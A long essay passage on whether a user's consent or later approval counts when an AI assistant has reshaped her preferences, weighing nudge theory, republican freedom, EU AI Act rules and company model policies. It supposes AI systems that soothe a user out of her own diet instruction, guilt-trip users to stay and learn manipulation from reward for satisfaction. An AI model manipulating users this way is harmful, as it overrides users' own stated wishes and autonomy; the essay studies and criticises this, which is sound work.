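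Permitting only influence that the other person already endorses would not help parents justify shaping a small child's values, because the child has no settled outlook to consult. A parent deciding whether to teach generosity cannot first find out whether the child, deep down, agrees with Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness. Carlsmith thinks adults are partly unformed too, and that friends, lovers and artists keep shaping one another's values. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who dismissed the idea of a person free of all outside influence as a "philosophical fantasy".

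The best answer is that step 2 rules out only setting a standard in order to pass it, not all influence. Most parents who teach a child to share are not doing so to win the child's approval later. But if a parent raises a child to regard obedience as the highest virtue because obedience is convenient, most people would give the child's later gratitude less weight. So step 2 seems to distinguish between cases of upbringing roughly as we would want.

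Lewis drew a related contrast between two Roman fathers. One believes that it is noble to die for Rome, and passes on to his son a standard he accepts himself. The other doesn't believe it but finds it useful for his son to believe it, and he treats the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chickens.

Sincerity isn't enough, however, because the company behind Alice's assistant might sincerely believe that worrying about food is bad for people. Carlsmith argues that even someone with objectively correct values would not be entitled to brainwash others into sharing them. He thinks it matters whether people agreed to an interaction that might change their values, whether they understood it, and whether they were free to refuse. He also thinks the method matters, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain directly, as developers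 adjust a neural network during training.

By these measures, the soothing assistant compares badly with both a good parent and a persuasive friend. Alice chose to use it, but she did not know that its training rewarded whatever satisfied her. She can stop using it, though the soothing makes her less likely to. Unlike a small child, she had formed and stated a considered view of the matter before the influence began.

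### What AI adds to advertising

Advertising is a closer comparison, because advertisers do want something in return. Yet few people think a burger advertisement invalidates the purchase of a burger. Hayek would say this is because the advertiser is only one influence among many. He added that even if each consumer heard from just one producer, the example of other consumers would soon outweigh that producer's influence.

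Personal targeting makes influence harder to notice and to challenge. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, discusses AI systems that "nudge" people, or steer their choices without removing any options. If one person sees warnings about sugar and another does not, they have no shared experience to base a public complaint on. If everyone received different nudges, Koralus suggests, all they might have in common is a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest".

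Scale weakens Hayek's protection more directly. The friends who might have set Alice a different example may be using the same assistant. A single system can also influence many parts of one person's life. An employer that enrols its staff in a pension by default influences one decision, whereas there may be no limit to the decisions people make with AI's help. Koralus points out that we partly discover our values by making decisions. A system involved in enough of them could therefore shape the criteria people use to judge their options, including whether to keep using the system, which would be very close to setting a standard in order to pass it.

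Koralus presents this as a risk, not a finding, and he gives reasons to doubt that nudges are powerful. Researchers have struggled to find wordings of a choice that make a large and reliable difference, and some of the effects they did find shrink with experience. He cites an analysis that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. An AI might compensate by giving many weak nudges and learning from each response, but someone would have to show that this works.

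Quick feedback helps with such learning. An advertiser may wait weeks for sales figures, whereas a chatbot gets a reaction in seconds and can adjust its next sentence. A new version of a model can also reach millions of users before teachers, journalists or regulators notice anything. But a company that wants to withdraw a harmful version can do so just as quickly.

Whether an AI system is used to change preferences depends on the operator's interest, which probably matters most for step 2. A language tutor may be personal, fast and widely used, and nobody minds if it makes pupils enjoy French. Alice's approval, however, is suspect because the company had an interest in producing it. Koralus asks whom an AI system really serves. He doubts that anyone would freely buy an assistant that confronts them with gruesome warnings about fizzy drinks, and he infers that personalised nudges of this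 kind would require central control. Alice is a counterexample, since she asked for an assistant that would get in her way. But her case also shows why his question is a good one, because an assistant that served her would have kept to her instruction or openly questioned it.

These features all come in degrees, and so does von Weizsäcker's influence monopoly. Alice still has a doctor, friends and other sources of advice. Someone who lives alone and takes every question to the same chatbot is much closer to being under such a monopoly.

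### Preferences from before the change

Even if the assistant changes what Alice wants now, it cannot change what she has already said. Her first instruction therefore provides a standard that the assistant did not set. Step 3 applies to her present and future approval, but not to her earlier view. Even if her later satisfaction cannot justify the fast food, we can still judge whether the assistant acted acceptably by the standards she held beforehand.

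This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can tell what Alice wants, but it will not work for everyone. The terminally ill patients may have had no settled preference before they saw the form, and people who have used AI assistants since childhood may have no relevant views from before the influence began.

Alice's earlier preferences also came from somewhere. Her concern for her health may have come from her parents, a magazine or another AI system. Step 2 does not disqualify it, because the company that now has to justify itself did not instil it. A more serious difficulty is that preferences go out of date. If Alice's doctor tells her that she has fully recovered, it would be odd to hold her to the old rules out of respect for her wishes. An earlier preference may be good evidence of what she wanted but not a good guide to what anyone should do for her today, so which of her preferences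 an assistant should serve is a separate question.

### Power that nobody has used

Suppose the company could have soothed Alice into eating burgers but never did, and she gave up her diet after a bad week at work. Her consent then seems as good as anyone's. Many surgeons could deceive their patients, but this does not invalidate the consent of patients who hear the truth. Step 4 therefore does not follow from step 3, because having a power is not the same as using it.

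Philip Pettit's theory of freedom offers a partial reply. *Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit 1996) revives the Roman republican idea that being free means not being subject to another person's arbitrary power. The opposite of a free person was a slave, and a slave is still a slave even if his master is kind and never interferes. Pettit later called this ideal "freedom as non-domination". On his view, Alice has a complaint against a company that can change her at will, even if it never does.

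Pettit also rejects the idea that people are free as long as nothing frustrates their wishes. *Freedom*, an explainer from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives his reason, which is that a prisoner would then become free just by coming to want whatever the warden allows. The soothing assistant is like a warden who also arranges for the prisoner's wishes to change.

Not all power over a person is arbitrary in this sense. Someone who wants to drink less might give a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and tell the friend not to return it until a day after being asked. The friend restricts the drinker's choices, but on terms the drinker set. Alice's first instruction gave her assistant the same kind of power over her meals. She did not give it the power to change what she wants, and she cannot direct how it uses that power.

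Critics reply that on this account domination is everywhere. Swan (*Three Concepts of Political Liberty*, 2003) considers it much too strong to count every ability to interfere as domination, because everybody has some ability to interfere with others. One response is to count only power that rests on a lasting inequality, which would include a company's power over users who cannot inspect its product but exclude a mugger's passing opportunity.

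*Freedom and Actual Interference* defends the rival view, on which freedom is the absence of interference. Supporters of that view can still favour regulation, since a law that interferes with people may prevent greater interference. The paper also recounts Pettit's claim that laws need not dominate citizens if they track the citizens' "avowed interests". An AI system that changes what people want could undermine this test, because it may also change what they avow. Republicans who want to restrain such a system would need controls that do not depend on its users' current wants, such as outside inspection.

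Even if Pettit is right, being dominated does not by itself make a person's consent invalid. Alice may be entitled to object to the company's power over her and still validly agree to a particular delivery. But the company's power, even unused, affects what other people can learn from her agreement. If they cannot check whether the company influenced her, they have to allow for the chance that it did, as they would with a witness someone could have bribed.

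### Whether the complaint defeats itself

Complaining that an assistant manufactured Alice's consent implies that people sometimes give consent that nobody manufactured. Similarly, forged banknotes are a problem only because genuine ones exist. If consent no longer mattered, faking it would not be wrong, so anyone who concludes that it no longer matters seems to lose the right to complain.

A defender of that conclusion could answer that the argument assumes the ordinary idea of consent only to show where it leads. If agreement counts only when it is independent of the party asking for it, then no agreement would count in a world of sufficiently powerful AI. This reply is coherent, just as one can use the rules of a game to show that nobody can win it. But it would show only that nobody in such a world gives valid consent, and we would still need the idea of consent to explain what had gone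 wrong.

Lewis's point about duty raises a deeper worry that if a company can decide what its users will think about consent, their idea of consent might not be able to serve as a check on that decision. Carlsmith answers that people can judge by the values they have now. Someone who could make herself love either joy or cruelty can refuse cruelty because she already loves joy, and she needs no standard outside all her values to do so. He compares Lewis's mistake to thinking that we can't talk sensibly about dogs today because someone may have the power to make "dog" mean cats in future.

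This is a good answer for Alice before the soothing, and for anyone else whose idea of consent is intact. It is less helpful if the influence has already changed everyone so deeply that nobody would object. Those people would also judge by their current values, and they would approve of what the company did. We can say that, by our standards, the company wronged them, but without something like Lewis's Tao there may be no neutral way to settle the disagreement. However, a company would need far more power than step 3 describes to bring this about. It would have to control everyone's basic values, whereas a system that can win approval for a wide range of acts may leave most of those values unchanged.

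## Consent given from a desire the AI produced

When Alice asks the soothing assistant for fast food, she appears to release the company from her earlier instruction. Anyone who thinks her consent is void has to say why. The usual reasons are that the person was not competent, lacked information, was not free or never really agreed. Suppose the assistant told Alice no lies. She knows what fast food does to someone with her health problems, and she no longer minds.

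### The standard conditions

Doctors who assess competence usually check whether a patient can understand the facts, see that they apply to her, reason about her options and state a choice. They try not to judge her values. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion can be competent even if she learned the values behind her refusal from her parents. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) treat the capacity for self-determination as having a threshold, so that all adults who meet it have the full right to decide for themselves.

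Alice easily has enough. One hard case is a severely depressed patient who understands that she will die without treatment and does not care. But her illness seems to have damaged her ability to care about anything, whereas Alice has stopped worrying about one thing.

Alice also knows about the food. It is less clear whether she needs to know where her wish for it came from. People seldom know where their wishes come from, but sometimes it would matter to them. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty argued that a person does not validly consent if the other party deceives her about a deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have led her to refuse. The company told Alice no lies, but his argument extends naturally to facts it should have disclosed. If she would cancel the order on learning that training had rewarded the assistant for calming her, her consent is defective in an ordinary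 way, because she was not told about a deal-breaker.

This is probably the best of the standard objections, and the company could answer it by telling her. But disclosure works less well the more thorough the influence has been. Almost none of the terminally ill patients changed their choice when they learned about the ticked box. If the assistant had also removed Alice's dislike of being soothed, it could tell her everything and she would still order.

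As for freedom, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition on which coercion means reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. A robbery victim who hands over his wallet is reasoning well, but he has no other acceptable choice. Nobody has narrowed Alice's choices like this. A strong enough desire can also take away a person's freedom. A dealer who gives away heroin and later sells it to the same people threatens nobody, but they can hardly refuse. Some people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, which may be a mild version of the same thing. Alice's appetite is ordinary, and she would eat a salad if the burger restaurant were closed.

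Finally, she agreed to the meal but not to the soothing, which nobody asked her about. She typed the request and confirmed the order, which is more than someone does by leaving a box ticked. But if a company needs permission to change what someone cares about, her consent to the meal cannot supply it, just as a patient's consent to physiotherapy does not excuse a surgeon who had operated without asking.

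So consent from a produced desire can meet all the standard conditions. Either Alice validly consented to the meal and can complain only about the soothing, or those conditions are incomplete.

### Will or waiver

One reason to lengthen the list is that consent may matter because it expresses a person's will. On this "will view", agreement that comes from an implanted desire does not express the person's will, much like a signature given under hypnosis. On this view, it does not matter who implanted the desire, or whether anyone did.

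That seems too strict. A man who wakes from a head injury with a new love of opera could not validly consent to pay for a ticket. The restaurant that sold Alice her burger would have no valid agreement with her either, even though it knew nothing about her assistant. The will view also needs a way to tell a person's own desires from alien ones.

The main alternative, the "waiver view", starts from Dougherty's description of consent as releasing people from duties. Consent is then a power that people exercise by a deliberate act, possibly for bad reasons. Someone who lends his car because a song put him in a generous mood has still lent it. The history of a desire matters only if the party who benefits from the consent produced that desire by wrongful influence. The opera lover can buy his ticket and the restaurant can rely on Alice's order, but the company cannot treat her request as cancelling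 her first instruction if its soothing was wrongful. Similarly, under English contract law, someone who signs under a third party's undue influence is generally bound unless the other side knew or should have known of the influence.

Sarah Buss gave some indirect support to the waiver view in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005). She argued that manipulation and deception do not usually stop people from governing themselves. Nobody sees everything that moves her to act, and many people are glad to have had romances that began with calculated charm. If Buss is right, a manipulated person's consent may express her will well enough, and the wrong would lie in how the manipulator treated her.

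The waiver view gives better answers in these cases, but it has a gap when many companies each have a small influence. If a hundred apps each made Alice slightly more relaxed about food, perhaps no single company would have wronged her, and they could all profit from a change she never authorised. The view also needs a separate account of what the company did wrong, because it explains nothing if "wrongful" influence just means influence that makes consent invalid.

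### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is the obvious candidate for what might invalidate the consent, since the company made no threats and told no lies. Carroll and colleagues classify proposed definitions of AI manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change a user if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by diagramming causes and effects and checking whether any path leads from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. If a recommender system picks each post only to get the next click, the user's future tastes don't affect its reward. They do affect it if the system maximises clicks over a month, because today's post affects what the user will want to click on next week.

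This criterion is useful because engineers can change what they reward. But a maths tutoring system also has an incentive to change what its pupils believe, and people don't usually call that manipulation. The criterion would miss a chatbot that learned from characters in novels how to make people feel guilty, if its reward never depended on changing anyone.

Some definitions also require intent, because a system may have an incentive and not act on it. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends to influence someone if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about the system's mind and does not excuse its designers. Henry Ashton, a co-author, offers a more exact test. A system intends a result if it has other options, can detect the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

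The soothing assistant may fail this test, because a model can learn to soothe people without predicting how that will affect them. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower bar for human manipulators, who need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. That seems a better standard for the company, which aimed to satisfy customers and did not check how its assistant did so.

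Many definitions of manipulation centre on covertness. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her.

Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. But suppose a companion app tells a user that it will be lonely if she logs off. She sees what it is doing, feels guilty anyway and stays another hour. The app gave her no good reason to stay, and she was free to leave, so this seems to be neither persuasion nor coercion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman,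 2023) gives guilt trips as a classic example of manipulation that the victim can recognise.

Harm is a natural criterion for regulators, but some influence that looks manipulative does good. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, partly because changing a default takes effort. To decide whether an influence harmed someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues reject simply comparing people with how they were at the start, because people change anyway and often for the better. Under that method, a news service that keeps its readers informed would count as harming them by changing them.

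Influence can fail to meet several of these criteria at once. In a hypothetical case, Alice's assistant begins every conversation by disclosing that it adapts to whatever satisfies her and may change what she cares about. Nobody at the company wants her to care less about her health, and she enjoys feeling calmer. This influence is open, unintended and pleasant, so it falls outside the definition proposed by Susser and his co-authors.

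The philosopher Robert Noggle suggested in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulators try to move a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulators themselves regard as ideal. This definition covers guilt trips and a father who teaches his son a patriotism that the father privately thinks foolish. But it would not count a company as manipulative for getting people to worry less about food if the company sincerely thinks they worry too much. It is also hard to apply to software, which may have no ideals.

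We may not need a complete definition of manipulation to decide whether Alice released the company from her instruction. How the assistant changed her attitude matters more. If it gave her reasons that she could examine and reject, the company can rely on her agreement. If training selected whatever responses produced satisfaction, and these changed her attitude without giving her reasons, the company is relying on agreement that its own product was shaped to produce. That seems unfair to her even with the notice, unless she had agreed to let the assistant change her in this way.

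### Agreeing in advance to be changed

Some people want an AI system to change them. Omar hates exercise, wishes he didn't, and asks his assistant to make him want it. Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Franklin and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Colburn the worry that unconscious methods of changing preferences interfere with autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. Omar's request helps with this worry because he will know why he has started to enjoy running.

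But Omar hasn't specified how the assistant may change him, or how much. It could praise him after each run, which he might welcome, or make him ashamed of his body, which he might hate. Valid consent should therefore cover the methods as well as the aim. It should also limit the change, since Omar probably doesn't want to become someone who trains through injuries.

Withdrawing consent is harder because, although Omar can stop whenever he likes, he may no longer want to if the assistant goes too far. He could protect himself by arranging, before he starts, for a review after six weeks. The assistant would then stop encouraging him for two weeks, show him what he originally asked for and let him decide whether to continue. He could also give a friend the power to switch the encouragement off. The break would not undo what had already happened, but the assistant would not be influencing him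 while he decided.

Alice's first instruction was different because she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests, not to change what she wants. Psychiatric patients sometimes make similar arrangements. Someone with bipolar disorder may agree while well to treatment she expects to refuse during a manic episode. Such an agreement is easier to defend if it specifies the situation it covers and expires after a set time.

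People can usually withdraw consent at any time, and an instruction that Alice could never cancel would take this power away from her. A reasonable compromise would be to delay any cancellation by a day, as with the drinks-cabinet key.

A user might authorise an assistant to change her values and to ignore any later objection. Such consent should probably never count as valid. Her objection might be the only sign that the change had gone wrong, and she would have agreed to have it ignored before knowing what the change was like.

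Most users never make a request like Omar's or Alice's. They accept general terms that mention personalisation. Those terms permit at most what a user could reasonably expect, such as a music app putting songs she likes near the top. The terms do not permit an assistant to make her care less about her health, just as a hospital's admission form does not permit an operation that nobody mentioned.

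A company cannot ask permission every time its chatbot influences someone, because almost every answer does so slightly. A sensible rule would require specific permission when a system is designed, or likely, to make a lasting change in what a user cares about. The deeper the change and the harder it is to reverse, the more the company should explain beforehand.

Companies could also ask users how they want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook's owner could ask people how much time they would like to spend on the site next month, and its recommender system could take the answer into account. Such an answer is much more specific than agreement to general terms, and users could revise it every month. But a company that earns money from people's attention has a reason to ignore their answers.

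### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025, the European Commission set out its interpretation of the article in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The Commission explains in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

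The article applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses a manipulative system, so it covers the company behind Alice's assistant and any other business that deploys it.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if a system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones.

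The Commission interprets all this broadly. It counts a technique as subliminal if people are unaware of how it works, or of its effects on how they form values and opinions. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this criterion "highly subjective". The Commission also applies the word "purposefully" to systems that learned manipulative techniques by imitating their training data or exploiting human feedback, even if the company didn't plan this. The soothing assistant probably meets this condition, because it learned to soothe people in order to satisfy them. The Commission excludes incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. It includes manipulation that people notice but cannot resist, which could cover some guilt trips.

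The technique must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so an unintended effect is enough. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. So if nobody told Alice about the soothing, she may not have made an informed decision, however much she knew about the food.

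The system must also cause people "to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". This would be hard to prove in Alice's case, but the Commission accepts evidence that the technique was likely to have this effect on an average member of the group it influenced. If the manipulation is highly personalised, regulators may consider its effect on a particular person instead.

Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to adopt unhealthy habits or exercise dangerously. If users are likely to suffer serious health problems, the ban can apply even though the company meant to help them. A version of Alice's assistant that kept her on unhealthy meals could well meet this condition.

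Because the ban requires harm, a good deal of manipulation falls outside it. The Commission says the ban would not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefits outweigh temporary discomfort. It does not require the users' consent in this example. It says the same of a companion chatbot that is designed to seem human and makes users more engaged, as long as it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' experiment might therefore be legal.

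So Article 5(1)(a) protects people from harmful manipulation, which is narrower than protecting their right to decide who may change their preferences. Other European laws cover some of what it leaves out. Consumer law, for example, prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices even if they don't cause significant harm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The bans took effect on 2 December. The amendment also gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, but the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that it did not suspend or delay the existing prohibitions, including the one on manipulation.

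### A changed preference and an informed decision

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman criticised the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 for covering behaviour but ignoring preferences. They argued that a system which learns what someone likes and adjusts what it shows her will change what she does and eventually what she likes. They warned that a rule about behaviour could miss a system that distorts her preferences long before her behaviour changes. They proposed explicitly banning AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate people's preferences.

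The final article still refers to behaviour and decisions. Suppose the assistant gradually soothes Alice between January and May. In June, she reads an accurate account of the risks of fast food and of how the assistant has affected her, and then orders a burger. Her decision seems informed, even though the assistant produced the preference behind it.

One argument a regulator could make for applying the ban is that Alice made the harmful decision earlier, when she dropped her instruction without knowing what the assistant was doing to her. Harm that came later could still count, because the Commission says that its timing does not matter. But if Alice changed gradually, it may be hard to identify any such decision.

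The other argument relies on the Commission's description of impairment as a reduced ability to make "informed and autonomous decisions". Perhaps Alice's June decision was informed but not autonomous. But the Commission added the words "and autonomous", which do not appear in the article. The Commission also says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. So the gap that Franklin and his co-authors identified is smaller than it was, but probably still exists.

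Their own definition of an informed decision might close it. They require that the person understands the relevant facts, has accurate and sufficient information, knows how far the AI may be influencing her, and is free from manipulative techniques. But if being informed includes being free from manipulation, then all manipulation prevents informed decisions by definition. The requirement to show that a manipulative technique impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision would then be redundant.

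The proposed ban on manipulating preferences has problems too. Franklin and his co-authors define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. This includes even a passing taste for a song, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how "materially" was interpreted. Regulators would also have to prove that a system had changed someone's preferences, which researchers have found difficult even in controlled experiments. Behaviour is easier to observe, which is a fair reason to base a law with such heavy fines on it. It might be better to keep the existing ban and separately require companies to test for lasting changes in what their users want.

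### Company rules

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

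OpenAI puts more weight on whose purposes the influence serves. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, it forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. A separate rule prohibits sycophancy.

The soothing assistant might comply with OpenAI's rule about agendas, since it only tries to satisfy Alice, but it would probably break the rule against sycophancy. The assistant would break Anthropic's rule if the soothing worked without giving her reasons. Anthropic's disclosure test would be less useful against an assistant that announced what it was doing.

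Neither rule focuses on the user's permission, so neither gives much guidance on how specific Omar's request must be or how he can withdraw it. The rules also work only if the model's training supports them. If a company tells a model not to manipulate people but rewards it for satisfying them, it may get a model that soothes them anyway.

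## Whether later approval can justify changing a person

The company behind Alice's assistant might admit that she never agreed to be soothed, but defend soothing her by pointing to how she feels now. She is calmer, enjoys her meals and says she is glad the assistant helped her relax.

Economists have a more careful version of this defence. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that governments and employers may steer people's choices, without removing any options, if this makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) accepts that this is a mild form of paternalism, or steering people for their own good. The as-judged-by-themselves test is meant to limit that paternalism to helping people reach their own goals, much as a satnav may find a better route than the driver would to a place the driver has chosen.

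Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains the test. Suppose a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first because people tend to pick whatever comes first. The nudge is legitimate if a customer would approve of it afterwards under ideal conditions, with time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning. Nobody asks her, so the menu's designer has to work out what she would say. Pettigrew adds that she must approve of the nudge as well as the meal, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

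The ideal conditions would protect Alice if the assistant had persuaded her that burgers are harmless, because she would withdraw her approval once she saw the evidence. But they would not protect her if she already knows the risks and has stopped minding them.

### Approval that the nudge produced

Many of Sunstein's examples are easy to judge because the person wanted the result before anyone nudged them. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so he is glad of his doctor's text messages. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packets get him to quit. Cases like Ted's seem to be common, since 70% of the roughly 200 people Sunstein surveyed online said they had some problem with self-control.

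Mary is a harder case because she prefers whichever health plan she starts with. Whether the default is a cheap plan with limited cover or an expensive one with generous cover, she likes it and doesn't want to switch. Both defaults therefore pass the test, and Sunstein concedes that it gives no way to choose between them. He suggests asking directly which plan would be better for her, or looking at what informed people pick for themselves.

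Sunstein thinks the test of later approval limits what a designer can do. In his example, Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front, and then she enjoys salads. If she had disliked them, the nudge would have failed the test. This limits an employer who can only rearrange a cafeteria, but it would hardly limit one who could also make Gretchen like whatever she picked. Sunstein sees the danger and quotes the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the hero finally loves Big Brother. He maintains that later approval is still highly relevant to how well off people feel.

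Fabian and Dold (2022) object in *Agentic preferences* that relying on later approval permits manipulation. They discuss a proposal to give canteen customers smaller plates, on the theory that large plates create an illusion that makes people take too much. Customers were just as satisfied with the small plates. But small plates may instead work by suggesting how much it is normal to eat, which would introduce a bias rather than remove one. The customers' satisfaction is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is correct.

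The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people's later judgements are stable enough for the test. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation, and agrees after his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing. If the doctor had stressed the dangers of the operation, Thomas would have refused and been equally content. Sugden replies that Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis just before surgery and wish he had refused (reproduced in Collins, 2018, *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*). Someone then has to decide which context counts, and Thomas's own judgement cannot settle this because it changes with the context. Sugden concludes that Thaler and Sunstein need to assume "latent preferences" that stay the same in every context, which he thinks psychology does not support.

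Sugden was answering Sunstein's claim that people often have prior preferences but fail to satisfy them through ignorance or bias. This is surely true of Luke, who wants his medicine however anyone words the question, but it may not be true of Thomas. Sugden's point is especially troubling for AI assistants because an assistant can supply the context in which a user looks back on a change. Alice may go on approving only because the assistant keeps talking to her. Asking her after a month without it, with a friend who remembers why she wanted to eat better, would be fairer, but even this would not reveal a change that had become permanent.

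### Experiences that change what people value

In 2019 the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised a deeper objection to the test, which is that someone may approve of an influence afterwards only because it changed her values.

They had in mind what Paul calls transformative experiences. An experience transforms a person epistemically if it teaches her something she could not have learned without it. It transforms her personally if it changes her core preferences or, in Paul's words, "how you experience being yourself" (quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

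In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) explains why these experiences make it hard to choose rationally. On the standard theory, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be for her, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Someone without children cannot estimate the value of being a parent if she can only learn what it is like by becoming one. Parenthood may also change what she values, and the theory has no rule for choosing between her present values and her future ones.

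Alice faces only the second difficulty. She knows what burgers taste like and what a life with them would be like, but the assistant has changed how much she cares about her health.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that direct evidence about welfare might settle such cases, although the goods at stake may be hard to compare. An assistant that could make Alice glad of any diet would create the same problem for every choice she made about food.

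### "I'll be glad I did it"

People also use expected approval to justify their own decisions. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She knew she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. Her conclusion seems sensible. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby could also predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but it does not follow that she should have one now.

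We cannot dismiss the girl's future gladness as a mistake, because a young mother can be well informed and entirely reasonable in being glad that her child exists. Harman contrasts this with the unreasonable gladness of someone who takes a drug that makes her happy with terrible choices.

Harman traces the faulty reasoning to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no worse placed to judge, she should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible because the truth stays the same, so a person can treat her well-informed later self as an expert on it. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, partly because it depends on whom one loves. The mother loves her child, so she can reasonably prefer a world with that child in it, even if her life would have gone much better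 had she waited. The girl does not have this reason because she does not love that child yet.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love a child born in her twenties just as much. The reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" would therefore imply that she should both have a baby now and wait. Harman thinks this contradiction shows that something is wrong with the reasoning, but does not fully explain what. Someone could avoid the contradiction by concluding only that both choices are reasonable. But having a baby at fourteen is not reasonable when waiting would be so much better.

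Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves is closer to Alice's situation. A recruit who doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority may predict that the army will make her tough and obedient, and that she will then value those traits. Harman denies that this is a good reason to join. Alice's later calm about food is likewise not a good reason to soothe her.

Attachment can make later approval misleading, just as love can. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) considers the objection that parents are unreliable advisers about having children because they are glad their own children exist. Someone who has grown fond of a companion chatbot may likewise be sincerely glad she downloaded it, but her gladness is weak evidence that downloading it was good for her.

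### Asking before and after

Pettigrew uses two imaginary cases to show what goes wrong when a designer relies on approval. In both, someone without children is deciding whether to adopt, and the numbers represent how highly she values life with and without a child.

| Case | When she is judging | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before, or later if she does not adopt | 12 | 8 |
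| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before, or later if she does not adopt | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose the government nudges the woman in Happy Parent into adopting. If we ask her only afterwards, she approves by 128 to 4. But the government steered her towards the life she had ranked lower, and relied on the change in her to gain her approval. Pettigrew thinks this would horrify anyone who wanted governments to help people achieve their existing aims.

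The natural remedy is to ask her beforehand too. She would then object, because she values the childless life at 12 and parenthood at only 8.

The Unhappy Parent case shows why this remedy fails. Before adopting, the woman values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. Afterwards she values them at 12 and 8. She approves of adopting both times, yet she has gone from a life she valued at 120 to one she values at 12. Her approval depends only on which life she prefers at the time, so it doesn't reflect how much less she has come to value both. Pettigrew thinks she would do better to stay childless and put up with a slight regret.

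Similarly, someone might want a companion chatbot beforehand and dread losing it afterwards, yet enjoy her life much less than she did before she had it.

### Adding up a person's selves

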